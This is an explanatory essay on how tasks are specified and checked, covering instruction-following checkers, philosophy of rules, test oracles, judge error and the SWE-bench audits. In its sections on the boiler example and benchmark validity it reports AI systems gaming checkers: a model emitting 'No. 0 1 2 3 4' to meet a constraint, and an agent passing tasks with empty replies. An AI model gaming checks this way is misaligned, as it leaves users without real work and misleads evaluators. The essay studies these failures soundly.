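# Specifying Correct Task Completion and Telling Intelligent from Non-Intelligent Performance

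## What does it mean to complete a task correctly, and to do so intelligently?

Instruction following means doing what one has been asked to do. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now routinely test for it, because a model that ignores half of a user's request is not very useful. Any such test requires deciding what counts as completing the task. Software engineers have worked on this problem for decades, since a program can only be correct relative to a specification of what it should do. Philosophers of mind have worked on the related question of whether a correct answer is much evidence of intelligence in the person or machine that gave it.

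A *task* is an instruction together with the situation in which it is carried out, so "close the window" is a different task in a cold bedroom than at a computer screen. A *specification* states explicitly which results count as correct for a task. A *checker*, or verifier, is a program or judge that marks a result as a pass or a fail. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two layers that instructions often have. The *request* states what the response is for, and each *constraint* adds one condition the response must meet, such as a word limit or a forbidden letter.

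### The boiler reply

A property manager gives an assistant, who may be a person or a program, this instruction: "Reply to a tenant who reports a broken boiler in exactly three sentences, use the word 'repair' twice and use no commas." The request is to answer the tenant, and the other requirements are constraints on the reply. Here are three possible replies, with the marks a simple checker would give them.

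| Reply | Useful to the tenant? | Meets every constraint? | Checker's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry that your boiler has broken down. An engineer will come to repair it tomorrow between 9 and 11. If the repair needs a new part, we will bring you electric heaters the same day." | Yes | No, it has a comma | Fail |
| "Repair. Repair. Thanks." | No | Yes | Pass |
| "I am sorry that your boiler has broken down. An engineer will come to repair it tomorrow between 9 and 11. If the repair needs a new part we will bring you electric heaters the same day." | Yes | Yes | Pass |

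The checker here is a dozen lines of code that count the full stops, count the occurrences of "repair" regardless of case, and search for a comma. It has no access to the tenant's message, and none of these checks requires it.

Failing the reply with the comma is harsh but accurate, because the instruction bans commas. Passing "Repair. Repair. Thanks." is a *false acceptance*, in which the checker passes a result that does not follow the instruction. The opposite error is a *false rejection*, in which the checker fails a result that does follow it. For example, a good reply might contain a promise to send an engineer "at 9 a.m." and fail because the code counts the full stops in "a.m." as the ends of sentences.

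Language models do produce responses much like "Repair. Repair. Thanks.", a message nobody would send to a tenant. Yoon and colleagues show a case from DeepSeek V4 Pro using IFBench, a collection of test instructions that adds constraints to ordinary requests and checks them with a program. Given the request alone, the model wrote a proper explanation, which language models acting as judges scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. Given the same request plus a constraint to include exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and nothing else. The quality score fell to 2.00, but the checker gave full credit. This is one chosen example and the judges are themselves language models, but the string clearly doesn't answer the request.

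### A specification as a set of pairs

In computer science, *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) builds a specification from two parts. The precondition is the set of starting states in which the specification applies. The postcondition is a set of pairs, each joining a starting state to an acceptable result. One starting state may appear in many pairs, because more than one result can be acceptable. In their running example, the square root, the postcondition contains every pair of numbers in which the square of the output is approximately the input, so for an input of 9 both 3 and −3 are acceptable. The precondition must exclude negative numbers. Otherwise the specification would require a result where none exists, which Meyer and Weber call infeasible.

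A specification can accept several outputs for the same input. *Programming Without Refining*, a 2018 paper on what it means for one program to be more correct than another, gives an example that takes whole numbers and accepts any output from the input's square to its cube. For an input of 2, the acceptable outputs run from 4 to 8, and for 3 they run from 9 to 27. A program that squares its input is fully correct, and so is one that cubes it, although the two give different outputs for every input above 1. A program that always prints 4 is correct only for an input of 2.

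The same notation fits the boiler. Let *s* stand for the situation (the tenant's message, and what the manager knows about engineers and spare parts) and *r* for the text of the reply. The instruction then combines two sets of pairs:

$$C=\{(s,r) : r \text{ has three sentences, "repair" twice and no comma}\}$$

$$Q=\{(s,r) : r \text{ is a useful answer to } s\}$$

A reply is correct if its pair lies in both sets. Membership of *C* depends only on *r*. If the tenant's message were about a leaking roof or next door's dog instead of the boiler, "Repair. Repair. Thanks." would still satisfy *C*. Only *Q* relates the reply to the tenant's message, so *C* is simple to program, and a system can satisfy it without reading the message.

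Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, describes the two methods that researchers in language processing use to write down *Q*. One is to give a description, such as "translate this sentence", which relies on a notion of translation that the description does not supply. The other is to give a dataset of examples, pairs of inputs and outputs that competent people have produced. The examples can all be accurate and still pick out the wrong task. In Schlangen's example, a dataset of pictures and descriptions in which every picture shows a giraffe exemplifies giraffe description better than image description. Schlangen also writes the task as a mapping with one output for each input, which suits arithmetic better than letters to tenants, where thousands of different replies would be fine.

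If a task is defined by the results it accepts, then a new route to the same result leaves the task unchanged, but accepting more results changes it. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) applies this idea to a common testing method, which replays a saved solution to see whether it still works. The paper uses small simulated tasks, each with a main route to the goal and an approved backup. Of 96 original and altered versions, 64 kept the original task intact and possible to finish, but the replay worked on only 32 of those. It failed wherever the alteration disabled or renamed the main route, even though the backup still reached the goal. Yet it worked on all 16 versions that accepted an extra recipient, which made them different tasks. The study involved no AI system, so these counts give no error rate for real tests. They do show that comparison with a stored answer can reject correct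 work and accept incorrect work. A checker that compared boiler replies word for word with a model answer, for example, would fail nearly every good one.

This mathematics does not determine who chooses the set. Meyer and Weber use a single definition for programs and specifications, arguing that one engineer's implementation is another's specification. The difference lies in how people treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* draws on the philosopher Raymond Turner's idea that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact, meaning that when the two disagree, people fix the artefact, whereas with a descriptive model they would fix the model. The entry adds that this is an idealisation, since people do revise specifications, for instance when they find that the text misstates what the client meant.

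### From a correct result to an ability

So far we have considered what makes a result correct. We cannot tell from the table of replies what a correct result shows about its producer. On a day when the boiler is broken, the same useful reply without commas might come from an assistant who read the message and rang the engineer, or from a template sent to every tenant who writes in, whatever the message is about.

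*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) formalizes this gap. It defines a policy as a statement that narrows down how a system completes an input, and a correct policy as one that leads to exactly the correct outputs. A correct policy guarantees a correct output, but an incorrect policy can also produce one, as the program that always prints 4 does when the input is 2.

Testers nevertheless want to get from results to abilities, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for doing so. They had in mind tests of AI agents, programs that use tools and take many steps, but the conditions apply to any test:

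- *Task validity*: something can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question.
- *Outcome validity*: the score is positive if and only if the system did the task.

When a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) has both outcome validity and task validity, a positive score shows that the system finished the task, and finishing the task shows that it has the ability being tested. Both conditions are "if and only if" statements. The "only if" halves rule out undeserved credit, while the "if" halves rule out impossible tasks and checkers that reject good work, either of which would fail a capable system. Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven.

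"Repair. Repair. Thanks." breaks outcome validity because its score is positive even though the tenant still has no answer. Zhu and colleagues give τ-bench as an example of a failure of task validity. This simulated customer-service test deliberately includes impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent would look up the rule and refuse, but an agent that returns an empty response gets the same credit and passes 38% of the airline tasks that way.

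Redefining the boiler task to fit its test replaces one failure with the other. If the task is only to meet the three constraints, then "Repair. Repair. Thanks." completes it and the score is accurate. But the task then requires only the ability to arrange full stops, not the ability to follow an instruction, so the score lacks task validity as a measure of instruction following.

People can assess outcome validity by comparing the checker's marks with their own on a sample of results. Task validity is harder to establish because it is a claim about every possible way of solving the task. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, bases its argument for task validity on a taxonomy of the skills such work needs, and labels each task with the skills it covers. This is a sensible way to plan coverage, but it is weak evidence that a program can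 solve a task only if it has those skills. The labels record what the designers think a task requires, and a program may solve it another way.

Schlangen describes a more thorough check, which is to withhold the information that the ability would have to use and see whether a model still succeeds. When researchers did this with an early dataset of questions about pictures, models that never saw the pictures performed competitively. They had a *shortcut*, a method that gives correct results on a test without the ability that the test aims to measure. This check can refute a claim of task validity but cannot prove one, since another shortcut may remain. For the boiler test, the equivalent is to delete the tenant's message and see whether the score changes. With the checker in the table, a system could score full marks without the message.

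### Three senses of "intelligent"

Even if a test meets both conditions, whether success on it counts as "intelligent" depends on what the word means, which is disputed. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that "intelligent" in this debate means something like having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

On one view, intelligence consists in performing well. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with that of whether a computer could do well at passing for a person in written conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he took success as good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence, but did not claim that only things that pass could be intelligent. Block states a tidier version of this behavioural view in order to attack it.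 His version requires a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, so a lucky pass does not count.

Block holds that intelligence requires the right kind of inner process. Two systems could behave identically whatever questions they were asked, yet one could be intelligent while the other, which might look up its answers in a vast stored list, is not. The process need not be human, and Block would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the list-based machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Block's complaint among the standard objections to Turing's test and says that at least some of them can be answered.

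The remaining sense of intelligence is the ability to cope with what is new, which the AI researcher François Chollet has defined more precisely as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If a system has learned from thousands of good replies about broken boilers, a hundred more from it are weak evidence of intelligence in this sense. A better test is its answer to a tenant whose boiler works perfectly but keeps the baby awake with its hum.

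## Why can't a correct result be fully specified in advance?

The property manager who wants a reply about the boiler has not said what makes a reply useful. Suppose that, before the next tenant gets in touch, she defines a useful reply as one that apologises, gives a time for the repair and offers heaters if the work will take longer than a day. Then a tenant writes that his boiler has broken down and his kitchen smells of gas. A reply that apologises and promises an engineer tomorrow between 9 and 11 meets her definition, but it is dangerous because it does not tell him to get out and ring the gas emergency line.

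She can add a clause about gas, and later another about locked-out tenants. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have given different reasons to doubt that she could ever finish the list. Some of these reasons matter much more to a practical tester than others.

### Rules and their application

Even the words "add 2" don't fully specify the correct result. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a pupil who has learned to write out number series on orders such as "+2", and whose teacher has tested him up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. His earlier work fits equally well with both the order as the teacher meant it and an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

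If the teacher explains that the pupil must skip one number each time, the pupil still has to apply that explanation, and past 1000 he may again apply it in his own way. The same would be true of a rule for interpreting the explanation.

Saul Kripke built a more general argument from this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out its steps. Take a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as:

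$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If so, the answer that agrees with her past use is 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so her record does not refute the sceptic. The sceptic then allows that she remembers everything and fully knows her own mind and behaviour, and asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

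Kripke argues that every candidate for what fixes her meaning fails. She may have in mind a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule just as he reinterpreted "plus". Her dispositions, the answers she would give if asked, don't cover numbers too long for her to take in before she dies. People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry would answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if his dispositions fixed his meaning, 28 would be the right answer to the question as he meant it.

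This problem occurs in real computers. In the programming language Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 in the ordinary whole-number type gives −2,147,483,648. The machine's behaviour fits a quus-like function perfectly. A programmer who calls the result wrong is judging it by what she wanted the program to do, and no inspection of the machine would reveal what she wanted.

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". His solution appeals to the community, whose members say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. Philosophers still dispute both the argument and the solution. Simon Blackburn defends the appeal to dispositions by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though nobody will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be there unchanged, whereas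 a person would need a vastly larger brain to add the enormous numbers.

A tester does not have to settle this. Wittgenstein never concludes that "+2" is unclear, and he remarks that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. He says that for people with the same training, the order "add 3" completely determines every step. So the argument is a poor objection to any particular specification, since the pupil who writes 1004 is imaginary. It does show that a specification relies on its readers to apply it the same way, which its author cannot guarantee in the text. This matters more in practice when the reader is a machine trained differently from the author.

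### Open texture and the unstated "and so on"

Most instructions use words less precise than "add". The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, a cat next door later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and learning the word "cat" hasn't taught anyone whether to call this creature a cat.

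Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people waver over actual shades, and they could fix that with a sharper rule. Hardly anyone wavers over "gold", but a substance might turn up that passes every chemical test for gold and emits a new kind of radiation. Nobody can write a rule for such cases in advance, because nobody knows where the doubt will come from. This has happened with "mother", which was a settled word until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

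Many philosophers would reject the gold example because they think "gold" picks out a natural kind, whose boundary scientists will discover whatever speakers currently believe. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they find it intuitively correct that artefact words such as "chair" and "house" have open texture. Presumably "boiler" does too. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann conflates questions about meaning with questions about what speakers can know. That is a fair point against his theory, but a tester who can't say whether the result is a cat has the same problem whether the question is about meaning or knowledge.

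Open texture seldom delays work for long. Shapiro and Roberts note that when a new case appears, people can decide whether the word applies, let the word take on two senses, or coin a term such as "gestational mother". But they do this after the case appears, so a specification can be good enough for years and still need revision.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) used the same idea to explain why judges have to make choices. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Guidance on interpreting "vehicle" would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because guidance also consists of general words. Someone still has to decide whether roller skates are enough like a car in the ways that matter.

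Hart thought that rules have a core of clear cases surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart's opponent Lon Fuller denied that a rule's language could settle any case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few readers would think the ban on vehicles was meant for it. A checker that looked for wheels and an engine would wrongly flag the memorial as a violation. If Fuller is right, people need to know a rule's purpose to recognize even its clear cases.

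People giving instructions also leave out much that they never think to say. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone says "Shew the children a game," and the listener teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker can truthfully say he didn't mean that sort of game, even if he never thought of dice when he spoke. Wittgenstein also separates two uses of "and so on". In "Monday, Tuesday and so on", the phrase abbreviates a list that anyone could finish. After "2, 4, 6" it isn't an abbreviation, because nobody could write out the full list, and a teacher has to convey what it means by examples, practice and correction.

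The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied what people leave unstated in ordinary conversation. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he had students write down a short everyday conversation and then explain what the speakers had understood each other to mean. He kept asking them to be clearer and more accurate, but each explanation gave them more to explain, until they gave up and told him the task was impossible. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about machines in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), after filming people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The designers had written the system around a plan for each copying job. Suchman argued that people use a plan as a resource and work out the details as they go, relying on what they can see, while the copier could detect little beyond events such as a button press.

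### Cases nobody foresaw

Even a perfect language would not let the manager fully specify a correct result in advance. Hart argues that people who make rules do not know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring, so their aims are partly unsettled. When the authorities banned cars from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers. They did not decide whether quiet also matters more than the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car, because the question had never come up. A judge who asks what they wanted in that case may find that they have not yet decided.

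The gas leak differs from the toy car because the manager would have known at once what the reply should say if anyone had asked her about gas. She just left what she wanted out of her specification. But if a tenant with a newborn baby asks for a hotel room until the boiler works, the manager may have no view on hotels before she reads the message.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what each party must do in every circumstance that could arise. Practically all contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything and drafting has a cost. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that a designer who writes a reward (the score that an AI system learns to maximise) is in much the same position as someone who drafts a contract. They discuss a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes and knocks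 over a vase in its path. An employee with a contract to move boxes would walk round the vase even though the contract does not mention it, because courts and ordinary social norms supply the missing term, but the robot has only its reward, which does not cover the vase.

The manager could add a general clause such as "and be reasonable". The law does this when it requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. The standard covers every case, but as Hart points out, people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required of them. Fixing the meaning rigidly beforehand instead settles future cases "in the dark" and will settle some of them badly. So the manager will struggle to write a specification that both covers every message and is definite in advance.

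How much this matters depends on the task. Hart thinks firm rules work well where very few circumstances would change people's minds, as with a ban on killing, or where people mainly need *some* rule, as with which side of the road to drive on. A firm rule also works well for banning commas, but whether a reply helps a tenant depends on almost anything the tenant might write.

### What a finite set of tests leaves open

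The manager could define the task by giving examples of useful replies instead of describing one. Programmers do something similar when they test a program on selected inputs. Using examples raises Kripke's difficulty in a practical form. In a passage that Sider quotes, Kripke observes that he had only ever given himself finitely many examples of addition.

The size of the gap is easy to calculate. Take a program that reads ten bits, each of them 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. The bits might record ten facts about a tenant's message, such as whether it mentions gas, and the answer might be whether to send someone tonight. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. A function gives a yes or a no to each of them, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible functions. Testing 100 different inputs fixes 100 of the answers and leaves the other 924 free:

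$$\frac{2^{1024}}{2^{100}} = 2^{924} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{278}$$

All of these functions pass every test, but only one is the function the manager wanted. For any untested input, exactly half of them return yes and half return no, so the test results alone give no information about the 101st answer. Each further test halves the number of remaining functions, and two are left even after 1,023 tests. A tester could run all 1,024 tests here, but 100 bits would allow about $10^{30}$ inputs, and a tenant's message contains far more than 100 bits.

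Testing is more useful than this count suggests, because nearly all of those functions are arbitrary tables that nobody would write. Suppose a programmer finishes a program without seeing the tests, and a tester then picks 100 inputs at random. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing them all ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$). Passing is therefore good evidence about the program, if the test inputs resemble those it will receive in use and someone knows the right answers.

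Passing 100 random tests is weak evidence that a program handles rare cases correctly. The tests miss 924 of the 1,024 possible inputs, so a program that is wrong on only one input has about a 90% chance of passing, even if that input is the message about a gas leak. Choosing the simplest program that passes does not solve this, because if none of the 100 test messages mentions gas, the simplest program will probably ignore the bit that records it.

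### Tasks with a complete specification

One could reply that people hardly ever need a complete specification. Wittgenstein says that "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly, and that a signpost is in order if it does its job in normal circumstances. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would happen without it, not every misunderstanding that someone could imagine.

Bercovich (2026) gives a good example in *Good Benchmarks*, a guide that draws on Terminal Bench, a collection of hard tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. A language model acting as a judge flagged one instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Bercovich calls the assumption perfectly reasonable.

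But this defence holds only in normal circumstances. A manager who gives her three constraints to a human assistant can safely leave out "and do answer the tenant", because an assistant who wants to keep the job wouldn't send "Repair. Repair. Thanks." Once a system produces such a string, the omission matters, because the checker falsely accepts it. How much an author needs to specify therefore depends on who or what will carry out the instruction.

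Some tasks do have a complete specification. A correct sort returns a list that contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, with no number larger than the one after it. Both conditions are necessary, since a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the ordering condition. Together they determine exactly one correct output for every input. Hart says that rules could provide for everything in a world with a finite number of features whose combinations people knew, which helps explain why sorting can be fully specified. Its only relevant features are which numbers appear, how often and in what order. Formal proofs are similar, because a program can check every step against fixed rules.

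These specifications may not describe what the person wanted. If the list contains names, the right order can depend on the language, since Swedish puts Ö after Z and German dictionaries generally treat it like O. A manager who asks for her tenants "in order" may want them sorted by flat number or by how long each has been without heating.

Mathematicians face the same question when they translate a theorem into formal language. Fermat's Last Theorem states that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive", the statement is false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. A system told to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one line, and the proof checker would be right to accept the disproof. No proof checker can detect that the author meant to include "positive". A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended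 one, and a further formal specification would need the same comparison. Still, for this theorem that means reading one line carefully, which is much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

### When two experts write different checkers

Most test tasks are harder to specify than sorting numbers but easier than consoling a tenant. For these, Bercovich offers a rough criterion. Suppose two experts read the task and each writes a checker. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one checker will also pass the other. This is a sensible standard to settle for because it requires only that trained readers apply the instruction in the same way. Wittgenstein thought the same kind of agreement makes "add 3" definite.

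Experts can agree and still be wrong, however. Two programmers who take the manager's three constraints as the whole task would write nearly identical checkers, and both checkers would pass "Repair. Repair. Thanks." Bercovich accepts that an instruction can be "perfectly well specified and still wrong" when an author lets a language model write a page of requirements and nobody audits them.

The criterion also works partly by excluding tasks. Bercovich advises reviewers to reject anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". That is reasonable for his purpose, but it would probably exclude the useful reply to the tenant and much else that people ask of language models. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, even count following complex instructions as an ill-defined task, one where success takes interpretation or judgement.

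Bercovich reports that many test authors deliberately make a specification worse. They start with an instruction that an agent can carry out and delete words until the agent fails. The task then looks hard because the agent lacks a fact that the author has. Bercovich suggests putting the missing fact back as a check. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent could guess that fact. He bases this on reviewing tasks and doesn't count how often it happens.

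An author can also leave something out by accident. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, an earlier guide from April, describes an author whose model solution corrects misspelt invoices using a particular measure of word similarity. The solution works because the author also chose the misspellings and so already knew the answer. The author could as easily have chosen misspellings that this measure would miss.

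Longer instructions may not solve the problem, because each extra word may add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. It helps to know why two experts' checkers differ, because each of the four common causes needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | How the checkers differ | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: the word has borderline cases | "Keep the reply short." | One allows 50 words, the other 80 | A number |
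| Ambiguity: the words have more than one meaning | "Use the word 'repair' twice." | One requires exactly two uses, the other at least two | Asking the manager which she meant |
| Omission: the author left out something she knows | The manager does not mention that her engineers never work on Fridays | One accepts a Friday appointment, the other does not | Adding the fact |
| Disagreement: people want different results | The manager wants an apology, and the landlord's lawyer wants none in case it looks like an admission of fault | One requires an apology, the other forbids it | A decision about whose wish counts |

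Vagueness is often easy to remove if nobody minds where the line falls. Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. One question can resolve an ambiguity or an omission, provided somebody notices it in time, and whoever wrote a shortened test instruction could answer immediately. Hart's toy car resembles an omission, but the park authorities have no answer to give until they decide whether to allow it.

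Better wording does not resolve a real disagreement. The manager and the lawyer may understand "apologise" in the same way and still want opposite replies. An expert who writes a checker for them has to side with one of them, and people who read the scores will not know which unless the expert tells them.

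## What goes wrong when a program decides what is correct?

Suppose the manager overrules the lawyer, so that every reply must apologise. A tester still has to write a program that checks for apologies, because nobody wants to read thousands of replies by hand for each new model. The program will pass some replies that don't apologise and fail some that do. The tester can use simple arithmetic to predict how these errors distort a score, and in 2026 several groups measured such errors in tests that AI developers use.

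### How people build checkers

The simplest checker compares the output with a stored answer. This exact matching works for a sorted list, but if the stored answer to 68 + 57 is "125", it rejects "125.0" and "The answer is 125". Testers often avoid this problem by checking only the last number in the response. A system can then pass by answering 124 and adding "but I'm not certain, it could be 125".

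A rule instead checks the output for some property, as the boiler checker does when it counts full stops. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, wrote rules for 22 instructions, such as avoiding the word "however". Their rule for a title of at most ten words checked the first line of the response. Some responses began with a line of punctuation that opens a code block, and the rule accepted this line as a short title until Anand and Chattaraj found and fixed the bug. Their rule for citing two named sources was too strict and wrongly rejected three of the fifteen responses that they also marked by hand.

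The usual checker for code is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Because the tests cover only some inputs, they can pass a program that is wrong on others. They can also fail a correct program over a detail that wasn't in the instruction, such as the name of a function.

None of these methods is good at telling whether a reply apologises. "We regret the inconvenience" is an apology and "Sorry, but that's your problem" isn't, so a search for "sorry" would misjudge both. Testers therefore often give a language model a rubric, a list of questions about the response, and have it mark each one. But language models are bad at exact counting and may favour text they wrote themselves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning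 Models*, therefore use ordinary scripts to check word counts and keywords. For anything that takes judgement, they use a different model from the one that wrote the response.

A model judge can also be far too lenient. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that monitored AI agents handling real transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It points out that a report of no failures from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

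Small error rates in checking add up when a response has to pass many checks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of code and model judges, and counts a response as correct only if it satisfies every instruction in force. In half of the benchmark, tasks have an average of 12.8 such instructions. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of good work, independently of the others, a flawless response would pass 13 checks only about 77% of the time ($0.98^{13} \approx 0.77$).

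### The oracle problem

In software testing, a *test oracle* is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling whether a program did the right thing for a given input. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, considered programs that have no oracle, or for which working out the right output is too hard in practice. This is common, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer, as when they forecast next century's sea level.

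Barr and colleagues compare a real checker, or "oracle", *D* with an imaginary one, *G*, that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if it accepts only what *G* accepts, which rules out false accepts. It is complete if it accepts everything *G* accepts, which rules out false rejections. Either property is easy to get on its own, since a checker that fails everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Barr and colleagues say that an oracle can't in general be both, and that nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases.

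Testers therefore settle for partial oracles. They can watch for crashes, which are nearly always wrong. They can also use metamorphic testing, which checks a known relation between outputs when nobody knows the correct outputs. If a program finds the shortest route on a map of two-way streets, the route from the station to the museum should be as long as the route back. A program that breaks this relation has a fault. But a program that always answers "zero metres" satisfies it, so this check is complete but far from sound.

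When no automatic oracle is good enough, the last resort is a person, who knows the unwritten norms and expectations. People's time is expensive, though, and Barr and colleagues treat that cost as a research problem in its own right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle more modestly, as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed.

### What checker errors do to a score

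Let *p* be a system's true success rate, the share of tasks that it really completes. Let *r* be the false rejection rate, the share of correct results that the checker fails, and *a* the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect results that it passes. The checker passes 1 − *r* of the correct results and *a* of the incorrect ones, so

$$\text{observed score} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the same bias in scores from language-model judges. The example below shows how this bias affects the scores of three invented systems.

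| System | *p* | *r* | *a* | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with an ordinary style | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.540 + 0.020 = 0.560 |
| B, with an unusual style | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.527 + 0.019 = 0.546 |
| C, which solves nothing | 0 | Does not matter | 0.05 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |

B completes more tasks than A but ranks below it because the program wrongly rejects more of B's correct work. The difference in style might be as harmless as writing "9 a.m." where A writes "9 o'clock". B falls behind once its false rejection rate passes about 12.7%, less than three points above A's. C scores 5% without completing any tasks, much like the agent that earns credit on τ-bench by returning an empty response. A flawless system with A's style would score only 0.90.

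A tester who knows *r* and *a* can solve the formula for *p*:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed score} - a}{1 - r - a}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To apply it to a model judge, a tester must estimate *r* and *a* from a set of results that people have marked by hand (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

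However, *r* can differ between systems. If the tester measures it on A and applies it to B, the corrected figure for B is (0.546 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.58. That is still below A's 0.60, so the correction leaves the ranking wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) studies when corrected scores make the worse of two models look better.

The invented error rates are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar criticisms. It correctly classified an estimated 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones, which makes *r* 12.9% and *a* 3.2%. Correcting for these errors leaves an observed pass rate of 20% at about 20%, but lowers an observed pass rate of 5% to about 2%. When true successes are rare, most passes can be false acceptances.

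The correction also fails when too few results have been marked by hand. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether the items a language model recommends are in the catalogue. For one catalogue there were only three hand-marked examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The judge made 24 errors in all, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled, the overall rate was only four percentage points off. The judge was therefore accurate enough for estimating the average, but not for identifying which recommendations were wrong.

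### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a bug to fix. The unit tests that check the fix come from the change the project's own programmers made, and the model never sees them. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems for OpenAI, which kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

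OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many bad tests had survived this review. The new audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. OpenAI found material flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82).

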